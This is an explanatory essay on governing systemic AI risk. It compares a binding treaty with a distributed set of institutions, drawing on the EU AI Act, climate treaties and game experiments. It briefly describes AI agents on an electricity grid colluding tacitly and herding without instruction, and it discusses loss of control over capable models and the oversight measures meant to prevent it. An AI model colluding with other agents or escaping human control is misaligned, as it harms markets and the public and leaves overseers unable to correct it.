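# Governing systemic AI risk through many institutions instead of one agreement

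## What systemic AI risk is and who can act on it

Systemic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence harms a whole system, such as a financial market, a power grid or a society, through links, shared dependence or accumulation rather than one failure alone. The term comes from banking. It moved into AI policy as companies began to sell general-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots and similar tools, which other firms build into their own products. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable of these models. Most notable models come from the United States and China. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of them underpin applications in medicine, finance and education that affect billions of people.

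The methods governments use for dangerous products, such as testing, licensing and removal from the market, are poorly suited to systemic AI risk. The harm may not come from any one product, and the people who could notice it often can't pay for prevention or order a change. One response is a binding agreement, such as a treaty, that places legal duties on the states that join it. Another is a distributed arrangement, in which several institutions each handle part of the risk and share information, standards or review, with none in overall charge. Choosing between them requires some idea of what the risk is, and the definitions in use differ more than their shared name would lead a reader to expect.

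### Three meanings of one term

The meaning of systemic risk is fairly settled in finance. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace it to studies of the bank runs of the 1930s, when local failures set off others across the financial system. Kaufman and Scott, in one of the most cited definitions, described it as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system", rather than in one part. In light of the 2008 crisis, Schwarcz added a mechanism in which an event starts a series of losses that spread along a chain of institutions or markets. This describes a crash well but is less useful for harm that occurs without one. When a profession slowly loses a skill, for example, there is no triggering event, and much of the damage never appears as a financial loss.

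The European Union's AI Act kept the word "systemic" but applied it to a different kind of risk. Article 3(65), as given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers only a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread down the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this definition.

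Hacker and colleagues think the word "specific" in the definition is a mistake. They expect it to be read as covering only risks that are markedly higher in the newest models than in older ones, which would exclude a danger that is equally high in both. False statements by chatbots are hard to call specific to advanced models because they become less frequent as models advance, even though more people may rely on the newer ones. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 produced such errors at a rate of 40% and its successor GPT-4 at 29%. Fake sexual images of real people also fit the definition poorly, because image models well behind the frontier have produced them. A model can even lose its systemic label because a rival has overtaken it, while hospitals and banks keep using it as before.

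Hacker and colleagues also claim, more surprisingly, that an earlier EU law handles systemic risk better. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, lists systemic risks instead of defining the term: illegal content, effects on fundamental rights, effects on elections and public debate, and harm to minors and public health. None of these depends on how advanced the technology is or whether it affects the market. Legal scholars have criticised the open list for leaving its interpretation to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms. Hacker and colleagues are persuasive about the kinds of harm the older law covers, but the law applies to AI only where a large platform or search engine has built it in. It doesn't cover a model that a thousand hospitals use through ordinary software contracts.

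Bengio and colleagues, whose review of the science drew on more than 100 experts, define systemic risk in nearly the opposite way from the AI Act. They say systemic risks come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bengio and colleagues cover all four but classify them as malicious use or malfunction. The systemic risks they list are disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy. An official using the code and a reader of the review could therefore agree to "prioritise systemic risk" without having any of the same risks in mind. The examples in the AI Act's preamble, which *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks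 from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reproduces, are broader than the code's four and include major accidents and disruption of critical sectors.

The social definition also has a gap. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted market concentration and single points of failure as one of six systemic risks, according to *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to that edition. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and moves single points of failure to a chapter on the difficulties of managing risk. It still treats them as a serious problem, but anyone who reads only the pages headed "systemic risks" will miss the form of risk that a banker would recognise first. The financial idea of harm to a whole system is the best starting point for governing AI, provided it also includes harm that builds up slowly.

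### How the risk arises

Hacker and colleagues sort systemic AI risks by whether they lie in a single widely used model, in several models that fail together, in a model joined to a platform, or in a model built into an institution such as a police force. Someone who has to act will find it more useful to ask how the harm builds up, because that determines who could notice it.

Small harms can accumulate. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support had dropped by 6% three months after they began using it. No single clinic has much reason to raise an alarm, because the software may well catch more tumours than the staff ever did, and the loss stays hidden until the software is unavailable or wrong. The same loss across a whole health service could matter a great deal. However, this is only one study, and Bengio and colleagues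 call the step from individual losses to effects on a whole society highly speculative, with no method yet for measuring it.

Shared dependence is better understood because the financial sector has dealt with it before. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on financial regulation in the United Kingdom, describes how sensible choices by individual firms add up to a common weakness. Each bank picks a good model, but there are few suppliers, so many banks end up relying on the same one. If a popular model goes down, develops a systematic bias or has a flaw that attackers exploit, every bank that relies on it is affected at once. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified concentration among suppliers as a channel for systemic risk, and Parliament's Treasury Committee heard evidence that British firms rely too heavily on a few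 of them. A bank can work out whether it could switch suppliers in an emergency, but it cannot easily find out whether every other bank plans to switch to the same one. Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems to, since Bengio and colleagues report signs that separately developed models process information in similar ways.

Systemic risk can also arise from interactions between AI systems. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through a scenario in which AI agents, programs that pursue a goal with little supervision, trade power on an electricity grid. The harmful patterns it identifies include herding, where the agents move together and the market swings with them, and tacit collusion, where their behaviour comes to resemble price-fixing although nobody has told them to do it. Either can happen while every agent does what its owner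 wants. The scenario draws on recent research but does not describe an actual event, so it shows that the mechanism is plausible but not how often to expect it. The paper describes the study of such risks as only just beginning.

### Why tests of single models miss it

Most safety work examines one model at a time. A developer or an outside tester checks the model for dangerous abilities before release, then adds safeguards or restricts access. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this model-level governance and argue that it is becoming less effective.

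The three examples show how testing a system by itself can miss systemic risk. The tumour software could score perfectly on a test of how well it finds tumours, because the harm is that clinicians lose the ability to find them without it. A bank's model gets the same test results whether one bank uses it or two hundred do. Testing a trading agent alone cannot show whether it would collude with other agents. Goemans and colleagues call such cases diffusion effects, meaning the combined results of wide use and of contact between systems, and argue that nobody can predict them from the model.

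The tested model also often differs from the one people end up using. Buyers can give it more computing time for each answer, connect it to tools or other agents, or feed it restricted data that the developer never had, and each of these can raise its abilities after the test. Ordinary adjustments can also make a model less reliable. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed.

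Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer with an obvious interest in spreading duties to other firms. Their proposals should be read with care for that reason, but this does little to weaken the argument about tests, which anyone can check against the examples. They accept the objection that the underlying model still limits what users can do with it, and they want model tests to continue alongside checks on systems, companies, agents and cloud services. They also recommend testing several agents at once, which would catch some of the interaction risks that current tests miss but would not help the clinicians.

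### No single decision, and no single body of evidence

A decision point is a single act, such as signing a treaty or refusing a licence, that would settle how to handle a risk. Some AI risks have a decision point, or something close to one. For example, if tests show that an unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer can withhold it.

No single decision can resolve the loss of clinical skill, because hospitals set their own routines, medical schools decide what to teach, and software firms choose what to display on the screen. Where banks depend on the same model, a regulator could order it off the market if it were faulty, but if half the sector runs on it, the order would itself cause the feared outage. Bengio and colleagues make the milder point that repairs after deployment disrupt the operations that depend on a model. Even when no single decision can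 resolve a whole risk, one may resolve parts of it, and a binding agreement has the most to offer on those parts.

Evidence is scattered for much the same reason, and each source covers a different part of the risk. Developers publish reports on their own models, covering what they tested and chose to disclose. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study the risks of advanced models, test the models they can access. Academics run studies like the one on tumour detection, and financial supervisors survey the firms they oversee.

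Commercial secrecy makes systemic AI risk harder for outsiders to assess. Developers hold training data, internal test results and unreleased models that outsiders never see, sometimes for good reasons such as security. Bengio and colleagues give an example of something only a company can count. OpenAI's data suggest that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis, such as psychosis or mania. It is unknown whether the chatbot caused any of these crises, made them worse or was simply used by people already in trouble, and outside researchers have little access to the usage data that would help them find out.

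The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed public information on 24 countries. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The figure is rough because the sample is small and the scoring relies on what countries publish.

### Why precaution goes underfunded

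Even with perfect evidence, incentives would discourage precautions against systemic risk, because whoever takes one bears the full burden and receives only a small part of the benefit. This is a collective-action problem, in which each actor does better by leaving precautions to others even though everyone would be better off if all took them.

Careful, well-informed institutions can still spend too little on preventing a systemic failure. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty banks use the same AI model, and each could keep a second, different model ready for £2 million a year. Suppose also that each bank that does so lowers the expected cost of a sector-wide failure by £10 million, shared equally among the fifty. A bank acting alone would spend £2 million to gain £200,000, so it declines. If all fifty paid, each would spend £2 million and gain £10 million. A real bank would also protect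 itself against its own outages, which gives it more reason to pay, but it would still have no financial incentive to pay for the benefit to other banks.

Competition makes the problem worse for developers. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not, while many of the people who would benefit from the delay are not its customers. Bengio and colleagues find the same pattern between states, which may hesitate to slow their own industry if they expect others to press ahead. Legal liability should make whoever caused the harm pay for some of it, but it works poorly when a developer, an application builder, a deployer and a user all contributed and nobody can trace the harm to one choice. The difficulty of the problem also depends on whether safety depends on the least careful actor (a weakest-link problem) or on the sum of everyone's efforts (an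 aggregate-effort problem).

The spending figures are consistent with this account. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects that protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes technical work on resilience. Bengio and colleagues still judge that known spending on such work is small compared with overall investment in AI.

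### Who can see and who can compel

The World Internet Conference proposes that each actor's responsibilities should depend on how much it actually controls models and applications, what information it can access, and how well it can respond. This principle is sensible but hard to apply, because the actors who can see a risk seldom have the power to address it.

Regulators have the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, examine the models, require providers to reduce risks, and ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). But the Commission calls compliance dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice"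 and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Limited capacity also constrains the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the organisation Pour Demain, which found that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

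Cloud firms, which rent out the computers on which much AI runs, could in principle check who their customers are, look for suspicious content or watch for unusual surges in computing. Goemans and colleagues doubt that privacy law, customer contracts and costs would allow much of this, and they are unsure that firms could distinguish misuse from ordinary heavy use.

Standards bodies, where experts and firms agree on technical rules, cannot punish anyone, but legislation can give their standards legal effect. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, explains that a provider that follows the harmonised European standards is presumed to comply with the AI Act.

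| Actor | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Training data, internal tests, unreleased models and use of their own services; only part of what others build | Changes to their own models and terms of use; very little once they have published a model for anyone to download |
| Cloud firms | Who rents computing power and how much; the content of the work only in some services and within privacy law | Compliance with their contracts, on pain of losing the service |
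| Deployers (hospitals, banks and others that put AI to use) | Effects on their own staff and customers; not how exposed the rest of their sector is | Their own staff's use of AI; better terms from suppliers where they have bargaining power |
| National and EU regulators | Whatever the law entitles them to request; for the AI Office, documents and access to models | Within their jurisdiction and legal mandate, risk reduction, fines and removal from the market |
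| AI safety institutes | Models that developers let them test, sometimes before release, and public models | Usually nothing; access to unreleased models mostly rests on agreement |
| Standards bodies | Technical practice, as participating firms and experts describe it | Nothing directly; laws and contracts can give their standards force |
| International forums | Published research and what governments and companies choose to share | Nothing, unless states have accepted duties in a binding agreement |

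## Deciding whether a risk needs one binding agreement

Governments take years to negotiate a binding agreement and can attempt only a few at a time, so they need to decide which risks justify one. They can ask whether protection depends on the least careful actor (a weakest-link problem) or on everyone's combined effort (an aggregate-effort problem), how fast the harm could come, whether outsiders could detect a breach, and how many actors matter. AI risks differ on all four questions. People who want a treaty on AI and people who want a looser arrangement often have different risks in mind, so naming those risks would resolve part of their disagreement.

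### Four questions about a risk

The economist Scott Barrett separated weakest-link from aggregate-effort problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a book about benefits that reach every country once anyone supplies them. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in *Book Review*, illustrates the weakest link with polio, which disappears only if every country eliminates it. Climate change is an aggregate-effort problem because it depends on total emissions, so inaction by Monaco would make no noticeable difference. Barrett also described benefits that a single capable country can supply for everyone, such as deflecting an asteroid.

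How much a lapse matters depends on whether one is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose six developers each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and each is 95% likely to keep the safeguard that prevents this. If their choices are independent, the probability that all six keep it is 0.95^6, or about 74%. If one lapse is enough for a disaster, that leaves about a one-in-four chance of failure. Now suppose the safeguard reduces some other harm in proportion to the number of firms that keep it. On average, it still provides 95% of the full benefit, because each firm that drops it removes only a sixth of the total.

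Adding firms makes the weakest-link result much worse but does not change the aggregate-effort result. With twelve developers, the chance that all of them keep the safeguard falls to 54%, and with twenty it falls to 36%. The chance also falls over time. If the 95% applies to a single year and years are independent, the original six firms have only about a 21% chance of going five years without a lapse. Raising every firm's reliability to 99% would increase the six firms' one-year chance from 74% to 94%. A binding agreement is attractive here because it could cover the least reliable firm, which is also the firm most likely to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

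Real developers do not choose independently. If one drops a safeguard to win customers, its rivals may follow, so lapses tend to cluster. Even in an aggregate-effort problem, most of the benefit can then disappear in a single year.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) borrows a scheme from the political scientist Louis Pauly that sorts risks by their complexity and by the time available to respond. A global financial crisis is complex and fast, while environmental damage is complex and slow. Tran observes that fast crises tempt states to act alone but also make the damage from failing to coordinate obvious. If a harm could be over in days, any duties have to be in place before it starts. A slow harm leaves time to try one response and replace it if it fails, which suits a group of institutions better than a fixed legal text.

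States are more likely to keep an agreement when they can see breaches, since a state that cannot check on its rivals has reason to suspect them. The number of actors to be governed also matters, because diplomats can bargain over the conduct of six companies and inspectors can visit them, but nobody can do this for every hospital that uses diagnostic software.

| Risk | Weakest actor or total effort | Speed | Could outsiders see a breach? | Actors who matter | What the answers favour |
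|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model that helps someone build a biological weapon | Mostly the weakest actor | Fast after misuse begins | Partly; testers can examine a public model but not a secret one | A few developers, more as the ability spreads | Binding duties on developers, with other defences behind them |
| Loss of control over the most capable models | The weakest actor | Possibly fast | Partly; large data centres are hard to hide, the work inside them is not | A few developers and two states | A binding agreement, if inspectors can verify it |
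| Many banks relying on one model | Mostly total effort | Slow to build up, fast when the model fails | Yes, if supervisors ask every bank | Hundreds of banks and a few suppliers | Financial supervisors working to shared standards |
| Loss of clinical skill | Total effort | Slow | Only through studies of staff | Thousands of hospitals and medical schools | A distributed arrangement |

The entries are rough judgements, and the column on weakest actors is the most open to dispute. A biological attacker needs materials as well as advice, so if suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, one careless AI developer no longer decides the outcome alone. Additional defences can make safety in a weakest-link problem depend less on the weakest actor, and they sometimes cost less than a treaty.

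### The case for many institutions

Much of the thinking behind distributed arrangements comes from climate policy. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described the overlapping institutions that governments had built instead of one comprehensive regime. They attributed this to differences in what states wanted, and argued that a loosely linked set of institutions could adapt over time and treat different parts of the problem differently. Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for work on how communities manage shared resources, made a related case for polycentric governance. She argued that cities, regions and firms can cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty, and that their efforts also serve as experiments. People who deal with one another repeatedly on a small scale also build trust more easily.

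Klein and Patrick (2024) apply the idea to AI in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. They give three reasons to prefer several institutions. First, explaining the science, widening access to the technology and limiting its military use call for different skills. Second, membership can vary by subject, with some subjects involving every country and others only a small coalition, or companies and civil society. Third, a regime complex can start work through declarations and shared norms while treaties remain out of reach. Klein and Patrick expect some of those norms to become binding law eventually, so their argument is partly about what to do first.

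Klein and Patrick acknowledge that with no institution in charge, efforts can overlap or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold any government to account. Dissatisfied states can also turn to a friendlier forum or set up a rival one. Climate governance is spread across treaties, a scientific panel (the IPCC), funds, development banks and a network of cities, and Klein and Patrick treat it as a reasonable precedent. They treat cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

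The climate precedent transfers well to some AI risks and badly to others. Ostrom's argument works because a tonne of carbon dioxide that one city avoids counts whatever other cities do. Similarly, a hospital that keeps its doctors' skills in practice helps whatever other hospitals do. But when five developers keep a safeguard, its benefit depends on whether a sixth abandons it. Experiments are also less appealing when a single failed one could cause the damage, which is the situation that treaty advocates mostly worry about.

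*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a central body with fragmented governance. A central body has more political weight, avoids duplicated effort and is easier for small countries to take part in, since few can staff delegations to dozens of forums. But it is slow to set up and hard to change. Rules strict enough to matter may also drive states away, while rules that everyone accepts may achieve little. The paper concludes that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could do better than fragmentation, but that locking in a bad one could be worse. Training the most capable models might be a coherent set of issues, though AI as a whole is not.

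### The case for a binding agreement

Advocates of a treaty on advanced AI worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in most fields. They argue that if any developer built such a system without being able to control it, everyone would bear the consequences. On this view, the risk is a weakest-link problem that could arrive fast and involves few actors for now. A company or country that stops development alone also gives the lead to a less careful rival. An agreement changes this because each party stops on the condition that the others do too.

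Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has long warned of this danger, set out such a proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train models and ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Because the parties would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and verify how they were used. The researchers acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and that new training methods could make limits on computing power less effective.

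Someone who accepts the premises about danger and control behind the case for a binding treaty will find it hard to see how a network of voluntary bodies could be enough. Most of the disagreement is about those premises. People who expect dangerous abilities to appear gradually, with time to fix problems after each failure, see less need to stop every developer at once. They also give more weight to the treaty's drawbacks, which include delayed benefits and a great deal of power for whoever runs the inspections.

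Binding agreements also have more ordinary advantages. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, a study of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, points out that a treaty comes with a governing body and a permanent secretariat to oversee its obligations. Uruguay relied on the convention to defend a tobacco measure before a tribunal. Member states later added a protocol on illicit trade, which they agreed in 2012 and which took force in 2018. A framework with later protocols would suit a technology that changes as fast as AI. The same study lists two main disadvantages: negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable text, and the costs come long before the benefits.

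On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most prominent recent call for an agreement. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support for countries that lack the means to apply these measures.

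It is unclear whether the framework would be binding. Guterres called on states to "begin discussions", and every item on the list could go into a treaty or into voluntary standards. According to Tan's (2026) Chinese-language report on the summit, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*, Guterres also said there was no single model for dealing with AI risks. That sounds closer to Klein and Patrick's approach than to a treaty on superintelligence. The deadline is also very short for a binding text. Formal negotiations on the tobacco convention began in 2000, and it entered into force in 2005.

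The summit strengthened one argument for a forum open to every country. allAfrica reports that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. She also agreed that governments should have a "kill switch" to cut off their use of a foreign company's models in an emergency, and wanted this written into the terms of sale. Such a clause would not require a treaty, but a country like Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, may struggle to secure the clause from a frontier developer on its own.

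### Whether two countries could settle it

Distributed arrangements make sense where no single decision would settle a risk. One objection to relying on them for advanced AI is that a few companies and two countries hold most of the computing power it needs. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the AI supercomputers the group had identified, and China about 15%. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of frontier models, hardly anyone else could continue at the same scale.

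For frontier training the objection is largely right. A decision point exists there, and any arrangement should account for it. But the two governments that could use it have reasons not to, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for Chatham House, a British policy institute. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to accept limits from abroad, and at present it prefers to shield them from regulation. China cannot accept verification that would let third parties examine confidential training processes and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Frontier training is concentrated enough that a deal between the two countries is possible, but for the same reason either can block it. In September 2026 President Trump convened technology executives, who signed an agreement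 focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

The objection also applies mainly to risks from training frontier models. A deal between the two governments could stop a dangerous training run because computing power is concentrated among the developers of those models. But hospitals, banks and ministries around the world use AI, and the same deal could do nothing for clinicians who are losing their skills. It would also give the governments little control over models that developers have already published for anyone to download. And it depends on frontier training continuing to need large numbers of scarce chips, which may not last.

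### What treaties have achieved

Even if the major powers signed, the record of treaties gives some reason for caution. Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review of that record in 2022. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. The team narrowed these to 82 studies covering 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus' interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier. They converted the results to a common statistical scale to compare outcomes as different as child labour and pollution.

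Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. They found no measurable effect overall for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters or security. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. For example, studies associated the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child with increases in child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it for the diplomatic credit and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

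The team then compared four treaty features: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement was associated with better results. Enforcement here meant measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing bodies. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also tended to do better, possibly because negotiators weaken a text each time they accommodate another country.

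These findings raise doubts about the Bridgetown list, which includes transparency and oversight but no penalties. The comparison is inexact because Guterres wants independent evaluation of AI models, while the treaties in the review provided for oversight of states. Still, anyone drafting a framework based on the list should explain why it would work better than the many earlier treaties with similar provisions. If the plan is to get every country to join first and add penalties later, the finding on smaller forums is also a problem.

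The review cannot show that adding sanctions to a treaty makes it work. States may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case the sanctions would partly reflect agreement rather than cause it. The common scale also mixes the size of an effect with how confidently a study detected it. And an average across environmental treaties is a poor guide to any one of them, including the treaty on the ozone layer. Effects were largest when states signed, much smaller when they ratified and absent when the treaty took legal force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may matter more than the law that comes out of it. If they are right, any forum that gets governments to negotiate seriously can provide some of a treaty's value.

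### Whether shared fear is enough

Supporters of a treaty sometimes hope that the prospect of catastrophe will make enforcement unnecessary, because no state would knowingly cause a disaster that it would suffer itself. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this idea in a game that 400 students at a German university played for real money in groups of ten.

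Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips in total, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and announced how much they would contribute, but these announcements were not binding.

In one version of the game, everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, or 15 each. If the other nine players bought their share, the tenth could avoid a €15 loss by spending €6 on 15 chips, so a player who trusted the others had no reason to cheat. In another version, a spinning wheel set the required number between 100 and 200 after everyone had paid. Each chip after the hundredth lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The buyer gained €0.15 from that, plus the usual €0.05, but paid €1 for the chip. Although the chip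 was worth €2 to the group, each player did better by leaving others to buy it.

Groups that knew the threshold avoided the disaster in 18 of 20 games, even when Barrett and Dannenberg made the size of the loss uncertain. Each of the two failures happened because one player gave far less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, disaster was inevitable in 16 of 20 games and at least 80% likely in the other four, and all twenty groups suffered it. The players had made more ambitious proposals, averaging about 166 chips, but bought fewer than 80.

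*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes a follow-up experiment with 500 students to find the point at which cooperation breaks down. In theory, a player should buy the last expensive chip only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the chip's net cost, which here is €15 divided by €0.95, or 15.8 chips. With a range of 10 chips, from 145 to 155, four of ten groups eliminated the danger and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. With a range of 20, from 140 to 160, no group avoided it.

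AI looks much more like the version with an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows at what level of ability or scale of training humans would lose control of a system, and some experts doubt that there is any such point. The EU AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations is an administrative line, and crossing it causes no particular change in the risk. The experiments suggest that under these conditions governments would announce bold targets and then do much less, even if they sincerely feared the outcome. They also suggest that better evidence could make little difference for years and then quite a lot once the uncertainty became small enough.

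Students playing once for a few euros differ greatly from governments, which negotiate for decades and can punish one another. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from this ability to punish that, where the threshold is uncertain, a treaty needs its own way to penalize governments that stay out.

### Ozone, Kyoto and Paris

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had such a means. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Twenty-four countries negotiated it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, and developed countries had stopped using CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* notes that only 46 countries ratified it at first, but they included all the major producers. Every country had joined by 2009. The World Meteorological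 Organization and the UN Environment Programme estimated in 2022 that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 level by about 2040.

Barrett's explanation, as Anomaly summarises it, is that members restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than complying, and each new member raised that cost. The restrictions also reassured members that their sacrifices would not simply move production elsewhere. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, had no comparable trade restrictions. Its limits applied to only 38 wealthy countries, so more than 150 others could benefit without cutting their emissions, and the wealthy ones had no assurance that their cuts would be enough.

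Anomaly fairly criticizes this explanation as incomplete, since it leaves open why the two treaties had such different terms. CFCs had cheap and effective substitutes, while clean energy was expensive at the time, especially for poor countries. Energy companies that stood to lose a lot also lobbied against Kyoto. The drafters in Montreal could include trade restrictions partly because compliance cost so little that few governments objected to the pressure.

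The 2015 Paris Agreement solved Kyoto's membership problem by letting each country choose its own target. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* sets out a useful test for such treaties, which is whether they give states reasons to join with deep commitments, stay in, and do what they promised. Paris got nearly every country to join but is weak on depth of commitment, continued membership and compliance. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in January 2025 (Zaelke 2026, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*). Barrett et al. (2024) now recommend narrow binding agreements for particular industries, enforced through trade, instead of large conferences where everyone must agree.

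A treaty on frontier AI would share some of Montreal's advantages. Frontier AI has few producers, and they depend on a supply chain for advanced chips that governments already restrict through export controls. Governments could also use market access as leverage. By the time of Bridgetown, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security. President Macron of France argued there that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before they could sell in a market. This would work much like the Montreal mechanism, but would apply to companies instead of countries.

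The differences are at least as large. A developer or an army that wants the most capable model would give up a lot by accepting a safer but less capable one. The Montreal Protocol's first members also included the United States and the other main producers, so their threats against outsiders were credible. A club of AI users without the United States or China would be threatening its own suppliers. It might win modest conditions on sales, such as testing or Mottley's kill switch, but it seems unlikely to force either country to stop training frontier models.

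### Drafting the text before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues accept that enforceable agreement on many aspects of AI is close to impossible today, but suggest that a crisis might change that, such as a cascade of AI failures in financial markets or the loss of control over a system. Severe and visible harm shortens the time for decisions and makes it harder for any one government to block them. One of their examples is the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Experts had understood the risk of nuclear accidents for years while governments agreed on little, but by that September states had adopted conventions on early notification and assistance.

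They advise preparing in advance. Governments would draft treaty texts in separate modules, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks, so that negotiators could quickly adopt whichever parts fitted the event. AI safety institutes would get a formal role in crises and the money to carry it out, and developers and governments would set up shutdown procedures and channels for sharing information. Wilkinson and colleagues found in their case studies that responses worked best when they built on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. A distributed arrangement would produce many of these preparations anyway, so a government can start work before choosing between the two approaches.

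It is much less certain how often a crisis leads to a good agreement. Most of the cases are crises that people remember because new rules followed, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. They also concede that crises tend to produce governance "of some kind", with no guarantee of quality. A text drafted for a failure in financial markets may be little use after an attack with a biological weapon, which is a good argument for drafting in modules.

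Advocates of a treaty on superintelligence see waiting as the central flaw, since the first serious loss of control might leave nobody able to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that their plan allows an earlier agreement and only prepares for the likely case in which there is none. Verification is the preparation that would help in both cases. A way to confirm how much computing a training run used without exposing the model's weights would weaken China's main objection to inspections, and engineers could start work on one before any crisis or treaty.

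## Turning scattered technical reports into one assessment

Governments need a common account of the evidence whether they want a treaty or a looser arrangement, but no single developer, regulator or university has much reason to write one. An assessment body is a group of experts with a mandate to write this account. Its members read the existing research, judge how far to trust it and summarise it for decision-makers, usually without running experiments of their own.

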